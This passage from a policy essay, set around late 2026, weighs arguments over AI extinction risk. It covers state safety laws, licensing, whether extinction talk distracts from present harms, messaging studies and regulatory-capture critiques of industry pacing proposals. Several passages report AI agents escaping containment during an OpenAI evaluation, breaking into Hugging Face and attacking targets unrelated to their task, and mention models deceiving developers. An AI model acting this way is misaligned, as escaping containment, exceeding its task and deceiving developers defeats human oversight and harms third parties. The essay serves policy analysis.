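The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, although legislators wrote the law partly to bring containment failures to light. A "critical safety incident" requires death or injury, a catastrophe that has already happened, or a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. No published account of the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known containment failure so far, describes deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion.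 OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, but lawyers could argue either way because the escape happened during an evaluation.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The governor negotiated a replacement without that ban. The law still has a shorter reporting deadline, and it requires large developers to submit a filing before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The filing resembles a licence, but it covers owners, addresses and contacts, so a company can complete it without showing that its models are safe.

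Preparations for New York's RAISE Act are well advanced. The registration portal is open, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help review companies' frameworks, and that a similar law in Illinois, also due to start in January, adds independent audits. California adopted standards for outside audits and a register of auditors in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

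The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. California's law also does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Duties that do not depend on extinction

Most of these duties would make sense even to someone who thinks AI cannot cause extinction. Protecting a model from theft is ordinary security for a valuable asset that criminals could misuse. Honest statements about risk protect customers and investors, much as securities law does. Many industries that pose no extinction risk have whistleblower rules. Reporting incidents helps other companies defend themselves, as Hugging Face's experience illustrates. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise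 Institute, a conservative think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This support from outside the group that fears extinction is some evidence that the case for these duties does not depend on that fear.

The quarterly reports on internal use can also be defended without appealing to extinction risk, though the case for them is less obvious. A few years ago, the objection that a model no customer has used is the company's own business would have been strong. But the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's internal testing, and the victim of a break-in would want the regulator to know about such tests.

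Concern about extinction matters more in deciding who must bear the burden of the rules. A rule that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations applies even to a model that only writes advertising. Someone concerned with discrimination or fraud would regulate by use instead, and would include many small models that decide who gets a loan or a job. Regulating by size makes sense mainly to people who expect the most capable models to pose the worst dangers. But California's legislators wrote that smaller models might also pose catastrophic risks in future, and required officials to recommend changes to the definitions every year.

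### Licensing

The licences that Bengio asked the Security Council for would go further than any of these laws, because a company would have to satisfy a regulator before going ahead. In California, a company can release a model on the day it publishes its risk summary, and the state can act afterwards if the summary was misleading. Stanciuc reports that Bengio complained to the Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He added that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a human had done them, which is nearly the test in California's law.

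Licensing is hard to defend without some belief that a very large disaster could happen, because it is much more burdensome than disclosure. It delays useful products along with dangerous ones, and critics say it favours large firms that can afford the paperwork. In the earlier example, a delay that caused 60,000 deaths was easy to justify if the risk of extinction was 1%, and barely worthwhile if it was 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore applies much more strongly to licensing than to incident reports. Supporters need not rely on extinction alone, since an engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would also justify considerable delay, but the probability of such a pandemic is uncertain too.

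A regulator would also have to decide what counts as enough evidence. Krueger points out that tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety, so a licensing body that insisted on proof would refuse everyone. Nuclear regulators license reactors without proof that an accident is impossible, because engineers can estimate how often one will happen from records of how often pumps and valves fail. An AI regulator could ask for similar evidence, such as evidence that containment holds and that staff can shut a system down, but it has hardly any records of failure to estimate the remaining risk from. The incident reports that California and New York require could begin to supply these records if the states defined incidents broadly enough to include failures that hurt nobody.

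## The objection that it draws attention from present harms

Critics of the extinction warning say that worrying about a hypothetical disaster draws attention from the people AI already harms. They think the public debate overlooks these people, much as a body that licensed only frontier models would never examine a small, ordinary program that keeps rejecting women from drug trials.

### What the critics say

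Lazar and colleagues published their reply on the day the 2023 statement appeared. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that rogue AI was not urgent, though they did not deny that a future system might wipe out humanity. By contrast, COVID-19 was still spreading, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change had very likely begun. They added that the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they really thought their next systems might kill everyone. Since the company heads had not, Lazar and his colleagues inferred that most signatories expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee.

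They wrote that AI was already doing concentrated harm and was sure to worsen inequality. They added that people using AI recklessly or maliciously could cause any disaster that a rogue system could, and much sooner. They wanted extreme risks to remain part of the discussion without dominating it, and they doubted that a society that neglected current AI problems would cope with future ones.

The point about urgency is much less convincing now. By September 2026, informed people inside the companies were talking about extinction within ten years, and AI agents had broken into real systems. The inference from the signatories' behaviour was also weak, since a company head may fear the technology but keep building it because rivals will not stop. But the point about practice still holds, because an inspectorate that has never audited a hiring program will have little experience when it audits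 something more dangerous.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, was among the researchers measuring AI's harms before extinction became a public topic. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. After the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Gebru and three co-authors replied that visions of an AI utopia or apocalypse distract from harms that companies are causing now, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

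Gebru repeated the criticism at a human rights conference that June, calling the extinction story a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025). Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased results and the loss of privacy. *Nature*'s editors agreed, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, which responds to their editorial.

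AlgorithmWatch makes a more philosophical case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say the campaign group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects the way many people reason about them. They object that discussions of superintelligence assume it will inevitably arrive, so people debate how to align it with human values instead of whether anyone should build it. They share Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to treating experts' guesses as measurements. They also think that extinction only looks like a neutral concern. Everyone wants to avoid it, but multiplying a small probability by countless future people leaves out rights and dignity, which cannot be added up in the same way.

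Müller and Spielkamp's last objection applies mainly to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Part of it doesn't apply to someone who counts only people alive today. But if that person ranked dangers by expected deaths alone, they would still put extinction first unless they thought it extremely unlikely.

The critics make three separate claims, and evidence for one of them says little about the others:

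- **Opinion:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **Resources:** money, laws and officials' time go to distant dangers instead of present ones.
- **Vocabulary:** "AI safety" comes to mean only catastrophes, so a person harmed by a biased program no longer seems to have a safety problem.

### Experiments on public opinion

The claim about opinion is the most thoroughly tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

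The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another saw five about present dangers, such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

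Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three scales. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it, "likelihood" was the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be. The table gives the effects Hoes and Gilardi report for the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

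| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
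| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The effects are small. An increase of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every hundred moving up one point while the rest stay the same. The headlines raised belief that AI is capable of causing existential harm. Six of the seven estimates for present harms were also positive, although only one was clearly distinguishable from chance.

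The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, but everyone in that study was American, while half of the people in the second were British. Nobody has checked whether the fall would recur in Britain.

In the third study, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and rated present harms as more likely. But they rated the impact of both about the same. Anyone who took extinction literally would presumably have rated its impact far higher, so the impact ratings may have reflected a general unease about AI.

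These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people dismiss bias or job losses. But the distraction argument is about choosing between dangers, which rating each one from 1 to 10 does not require. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the dangers, which is closer to a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. By 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of warnings, so the experiments could measure only the effect of slightly more exposure.

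Above all, the participants were members of the public, who do not write budgets or laws or set summit agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

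When the results came out, Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also did not think the distraction had happened in policy, because people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

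### Money, laws and officials' time

Swoboda and colleagues took the claim about resources to mean that talk of existential risk has four effects that draw effort away from present harms: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. They found little evidence that the talk caused any of these effects, and noted that work on one kind of harm can help with another. They concluded that the argument was "largely unsupported", although they accepted that there could be trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is hardly a neutral judge.

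One piece of their evidence is out of date. They cited Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a California bill on catastrophic risk, and his signing of bills against deepfakes, as signs that politicians still put present harms first. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. But within weeks he also signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, so California's legislators were evidently able to address both catastrophic risk and present harms.

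They also relied on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked at policy, Google searches and the funding of AI ethics organisations and found that interest in present harms had grown or held steady as extinction became a public topic. Individual grants fit this finding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That is roughly four times as much per year, though the foundation may have begun considering the grant before the extinction statement. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, has given to AI safety research. Both sides have gained money, and nobody can say how much the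 ethics organisations would have received without the extinction statement.

British government spending gives the critics better support. In 2023 the government set aside £100 million for the frontier AI taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it gave existing regulators a total of £10 million to prepare for AI, although they would have to deal with problems such as biased hiring software and leaked medical records. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in Great Britain, had a budget of about £17 million a year for all its work. The imbalance was reversed in the United States, where Congress gave the new safety institute $10 million in 2024 and the agency that handles discrimination at work received about $455 million.

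Neither comparison is quite fair. Testing frontier models requires expensive computers and engineers whom companies also want to hire, and the American discrimination agency spends very little of its money on AI. The British figures show that ministers put far more new money into frontier models than into preparing ordinary regulators, but not that the £100 million would otherwise have gone to equality inspectors.

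The first AI summit had a similar bias. Three of the four sessions on risk at Bletchley Park dealt with misuse, sudden advances or loss of control, and one covered effects on society such as bias and threats to elections. The organisers said that existing international processes and national laws were better places to handle those effects. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution mostly to others. This division of work is reasonable if the other bodies do their share.

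The later summits are a rough test of this objection. If concern about extinction had been drawing attention from present harms, those harms should have received more attention in Paris, where catastrophe was off the agenda. Instead, governments made only their vague promise about information integrity. They put investment and economic growth ahead of both extinction and present harms, which suggests that extinction was never the main distraction from present harms.

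Lawmaking has followed a similar pattern. In May 2025 the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, before it had passed any law on frontier models. The EU's AI Act has banned some present uses of AI since February 2025, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and guessing workers' emotions. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were due to follow in August 2026, but European lawmakers postponed them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, notes that lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down key parts of the Act. The Commission gained its power to fine the makers of frontier models on schedule in August 2026.

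Someone wrongly refused a loan by a program will therefore wait longer for protection than someone who fears a dangerous frontier model. Critics predicted this, but the cause seems to be different. The Commission proposed the delay because technical standards were late and companies complained about the burden. In the United States, protection against present harms also weakened for reasons unrelated to extinction. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Lawyers had relied on this legal theory to challenge biased algorithms.

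### What "safety" covers

The claim about vocabulary has stronger support. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has kept working on more distant dangers, and leads the Alignment Project, an international research fund. According to Müller and Spielkamp, the fund is based on the view that today's methods of controlling AI will probably not be enough for future systems.

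The EU's Code of Practice changed in a similar way. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. It is not among the four compulsory risks in the final version, although the AI Act's preamble mentions discrimination. A company can therefore assess every compulsory risk without testing whether its model treats women or ethnic minorities worse.

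Leading scientists have encouraged the distinction between extinction risk and present harms. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious" (Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). Critics fear that officials will conclude that present harms matter less. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in the review of research on anthropomorphism, call the result a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

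However, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons are near-term dangers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. Its list began with cyberattacks and included terrorist content. "Safety" has narrowed towards security, which suits governments that have never accepted the extinction warning. Usage varies, though. The international safety report still covers present harms such as scams, and European officials still have product safety in mind.

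### Messages that move people to act

The distraction argument depends on the assumption that talk of extinction can hold people's attention. Campaigners who fear extinction have begun to doubt this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want rules against catastrophic risk, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the warning has not produced a popular movement. They work for the Seismic Foundation, a communications agency and a think tank.

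In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six.

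Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid thoughts of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. An apparent exception is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did move the public. They explain that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. By the same reasoning, the break-ins of 2026, which happened after the test, may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

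The test also measured how compelling each message was relative to the others, without asking anyone to act on any of them. The same team's focus groups suggest this limitation matters, since people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political problem, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised study of 3,467 adults, run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. Each participant read about one kind of AI harm, and the researchers scored their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scale seems to set the strongest message at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants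 had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

The lab had set out to explain why majorities tell pollsters that they want stronger AI rules but few people campaign for them. Its director calls this a "mobilization gap" in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal. The lab's finding on the environment is consistent with another online experiment, in which Brodeur found that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies.

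The American and British studies have different results on jobs, but extinction ranks last in both. According to the essay on the British trial, about 300 people joined the biggest protest to date by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Marching in London takes more effort than signing a petition, so comparing the numbers overstates the difference in support. The essay also cites the Seismic Foundation's survey as showing that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey for concern holding steady at around 60%, so neither figure is safe to use.

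The case for extinction risk can still persuade people who spend time on it. At the Harvard event, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of those who responded afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. There was no comparison group.

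Legislators also seem to respond to the catastrophic argument. The essay reports that a three-person team at ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. If officials find extinction more compelling than the public does, experiments on ordinary people will miss the distraction among officials, which critics care about most.

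Trippenbach and colleagues propose using the difference by campaigning on children and jobs, then pressing for measures that also help against catastrophe, such as testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. They concede that such a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots. It also risks the opposite of what Gebru complained about, because parents who joined to protect their children might find that it had become a campaign about superintelligence.

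### When present harms add up

At the time of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She used "existential" to mean a threat to one person's life. Kasirzadeh uses it in the philosophers' sense and argues that enough harms like this might contribute to a disaster from which civilisation never recovers.

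She contrasts two routes to such a disaster. In what she calls the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, as in Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. In the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and trust between people, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

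Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040. AI assistants manipulate people with propaganda tailored to each person, criminals can get into power and communication networks through household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer believe officials, so governments cannot restore order or cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

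No single AI system intends any of this, and no single harm would have been enough. The argument depends on the connections between the harms. For example, mass surveillance destroys trust in government, and without that trust a blackout is much harder to manage. Electricity grids show the same pattern, since the failure of one power station can overload the next.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that they were far less connected than today's, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. But the pandemic is better evidence that crises spread than that they last, because the world recovered. Her scenario also ends in collapse and war with many survivors, so it describes an existential risk rather than an extinction risk. She answers a second objection, that nobody could track so many interactions,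 by calling for better monitoring and computer simulations of how the harms combine.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had made a related argument, that present AI harms can make other existential risks worse, and called for estimates of how likely this is. Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar chain of effects, in which violations of human rights erode democracy, and weakened democracies cannot cooperate against existential threats. They accuse longtermists of neglecting such chains because short ones are easier to model. The accusation is plausible, but long chains are also harder to verify. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction applies at least as strongly to a collapse with a dozen interacting causes.

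There is some evidence that experts worry about the harms that make up the accumulative route. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). These risks do not divide neatly into present and future ones.

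Kasirzadeh's view would change how governments organise their work on existential risk from AI. For the decisive route, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to the system that limits nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do to spot risks that could bring down the whole banking system. An equality commission would then help defend against existential risk, and ministers who funded only frontier testing would leave part of that risk unaddressed.

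But this also makes protecting people from present harms depend on a forecast. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications, and the drug-trial software that rejects women probably has none. A government that justified its anti-discrimination laws by the danger of collapse would have a reason to drop them if that danger turned out to be small, even though the women would still have been treated unfairly.

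## The objection that it serves the companies giving the warning

AI executives warn that their products might kill everyone, which is unusual for an industry. When scientists linked smoking to cancer, American cigarette makers agreed in 1953 to ask for more research. AlgorithmWatch notes that other industries copied them, while the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. It thinks AI executives emphasize the risks because a future danger makes documented harms look small, and because the makers of something so dangerous can claim that only they know how to handle it. Its main evidence is that Elon Musk and other executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe one themselves. That may show hypocrisy, but it does not show that the warnings were a deliberate strategy.

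### How a warning can become an advantage

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that should restrain them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Applied to extinction risk, the argument has five steps:

1. A company warns that the most advanced models could end humanity. Few outsiders have worked with such models, so officials ask the company to explain the danger.
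2. The company helps to define the danger. It has reason to place it in future models and careless rivals, and not in the products it already sells.
3. Officials ask what would help. The company recommends duties that it already meets or can easily afford, such as written risk assessments, audits and protection against theft.
4. Smaller rivals face the same costs with less money. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot meet some duties at all, because they cannot monitor or shut down a copy on someone else's computer.
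5. Legislators spend their time on catastrophe, and liability for ordinary damage, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, gets less of it.

None of this requires anyone to lie. AlgorithmWatch itself thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and pushed ahead, without any secret meeting. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why some American states banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they sincerely wanted people to drink less, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from a day without legal competition. The head of an AI company can sincerely believe the warning and also profit from it.

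David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, wrote that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation but the many small custom models that businesses use cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it, one with $500 million would spend 4%, and a start-up with $10 million could not operate.

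Lawmakers can remove much of this effect by exempting small firms. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so the start-up would be exempt. A company just above the threshold would still bear 80 times the giant's burden as a share of revenue, which is a real handicap for a challenger. The exemption also has a drawback, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

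### What Amodei asked for

Critics usually point to Anthropic's chief executive as their main example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a catastrophe well short of extinction.

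His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
- **Democratic coordination:** frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
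- **Global coordination:** the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He did not ask companies to stop training models, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". For anyone who suspects capture, this is the most damaging line in the essay, because he is promising that the order of the race will not change. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

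A common speed limit protects the leader if rivals were catching up, but it holds the leader back most if the leader was about to pull away by using its better models to build still better ones. Amodei says that recursive self-improvement has begun, so by his account Anthropic would give up more than its rivals. Someone who thinks he exaggerates the speed of self-improvement will conclude instead that Anthropic would gain.

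In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and supported keeping American export controls while seeking an agreement with Beijing. This national security argument has not reliably served his company. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The suspension would be surprising if Anthropic had captured its regulator. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* describes the company as trapped, because the administration's claims over its technology rest on a vision of American power that Anthropic openly embraces.

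Some critics have described Amodei's proposal as weaker than it was. Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in *Slippery slop* that he had proposed letting AI companies police themselves. Amodei had asked for regulation of all American frontier companies, and by 30 November he was calling for a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to develop the next one, and for government power to block training or release. Khan's description better fits the voluntary accord that followed, which the laboratories signed on 29 September at the White House, where President Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing, though Tam notes in *United States* that several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports and ways to shut systems down.

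### The antitrust waiver and the subscribers' suit

American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act, forbids competitors to agree to produce less, because that harms customers. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development this way, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover it. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

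The request met hostility on the left and the right. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned of "moat digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicted that pacing would enrich incumbents at the expense of start-ups and open-source developers. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

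Critics have reason to worry that a safety pact could work as a cartel, because both can contain the same promise. Each laboratory spends enormous sums on its next model partly because it expects the others to do so. If they all agreed to wait, they would all save money and could keep selling their current models, whether or not the next ones were dangerous. An outsider could tell a safety pact from a cartel only by checking how the companies used the time. An agreement to share test results carries much less of this risk because it does not limit what anyone produces.

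Companies may be able to cooperate on safety without a federal waiver. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that American states can authorise such cooperation. A Supreme Court doctrine from 1943 allows a state to replace competition with regulation if it supervises the result. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful in Europe if they do not stop new firms from entering the market.

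On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to an Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, not just parallel behaviour. The subscribers can point out that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. The companies can reply that Amodei asked for permission because they had not agreed on limits, and that Altman had said safety work need not wait for a waiver. American courts often take many months to decide whether such a suit may proceed, so the complaint was very probably still untested in early December.

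### Losing control of companies

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs AlgorithmWatch, made a different criticism when Finland and Norway published their Call for Control in September. He welcomed the wish to avert danger but said politicians were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself, according to cash.ch. Because a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, he wanted the EU and the US to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and to make developers liable. He thought the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives risked prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

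Khan makes the same case for the United States. Product liability law applies to defective goods, tort law punishes negligence, and consumer protection law covers firms that hurt people by failing to take adequate precautions. People have already filed many such suits against AI companies, and several judges have let them go forward. So liability has not receded in American courts, which is the last step of the capture argument. Khan also recalls that Meta began governing itself around 2018, and that almost a decade later jury trials revealed it had hidden evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

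Existing law has gaps where the 2026 incidents occurred. Huijts finds that the EU's AI Act generally leaves out internal research models and pre-market tests, and that European law on online platforms does little about them either. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Prosecutors could look for recklessness under other laws, and Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but Amodei says the economic damage was minimal, so a civil award might be small. Spielkamp's remedy would probably work better against products that have hurt customers than against experiments that nobody outside the company knows about.

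He also separates firms from technology too sharply. Tougher enforcement would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to contain its agents, but someone would still have needed to know how to do it.

Khan does not think existing law is enough either. She wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that special rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but would not change the markets in data, cloud computing and search that those companies depend on. They propose a new expert agency to cover safety, competition and surveillance.

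### Promises without force

Some of the companies' sharpest critics also believe in the catastrophic danger. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, coordinated an international appeal in 2025 for "red lines" that AI must not cross. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when ten AI companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026, CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

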